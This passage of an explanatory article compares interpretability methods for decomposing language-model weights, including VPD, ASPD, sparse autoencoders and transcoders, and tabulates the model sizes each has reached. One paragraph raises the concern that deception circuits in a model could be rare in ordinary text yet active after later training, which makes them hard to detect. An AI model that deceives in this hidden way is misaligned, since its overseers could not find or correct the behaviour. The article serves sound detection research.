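Whatever the chosen text doesn't use stays unexplained in Δ. Backup mechanisms can end up there even if they take part, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that this could be a bigger problem for their method than for a full decomposition. The model might then keep an ability even after someone removed the mechanism found for it.

A researcher also needs text where the behavior of interest occurs. A commenter on the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that circuits for deception might matter on perhaps one in 10,000 tokens of pretraining text, but could be active much more often after later training if they drove harmful behavior. A subset chosen from ordinary text could miss them. The method can't easily find behavior that nobody has thought to look for, even though finding such behavior is one of the main reasons to want a complete decomposition.

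### How large a model has each method reached?

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest with a full-data parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues went further in September by decomposing every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, but without VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive removal in any combination. The table separates results that cover all layers from those for single layers or other limited parts of a model. Apart from the July statement about VPD, these are large examples, not confirmed records:

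| Method | All layers | Limited parts of a model |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Four-layer model, attention and MLPs | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with poor interpretability |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small, attention and MLPs | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | GPT-2 small, attention and MLPs | Circuits in Qwen3.5-27B |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gemma-3-27B, each layer analyzed separately | One layer of GPT-4 |
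| Cross-layer transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku, MLPs only | |
| Transcoders with Lorsa | Qwen3-1.7B, attention and MLPs, one prompt at a time | |
| Neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, routed MLP experts only | |
| Weight-sparse training | Models with tens of millions of nonzero weights | |

Results described as covering "all layers" vary widely in how hard they are to achieve. Neurons need no decomposition, so researchers can study them in very large models without training anything new. ASPD's training doesn't test whether the model still works when all the replacements run together.

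ASPD can find directions in the original weights of a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, that affect fairly specific features, at least in one attention matrix. Cao and colleagues selected features from a separate sparse autoencoder, then deleted the components with the strongest effect on each feature from the matrix. With ASPD, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as when they deleted random components. With VPD, it was 0.9 times as concentrated. But Qwen-3-8B has 252 attention and MLP matrices, and decomposing each into 36,864 components, as in this test, would produce about 9.3 million components to label and connect.
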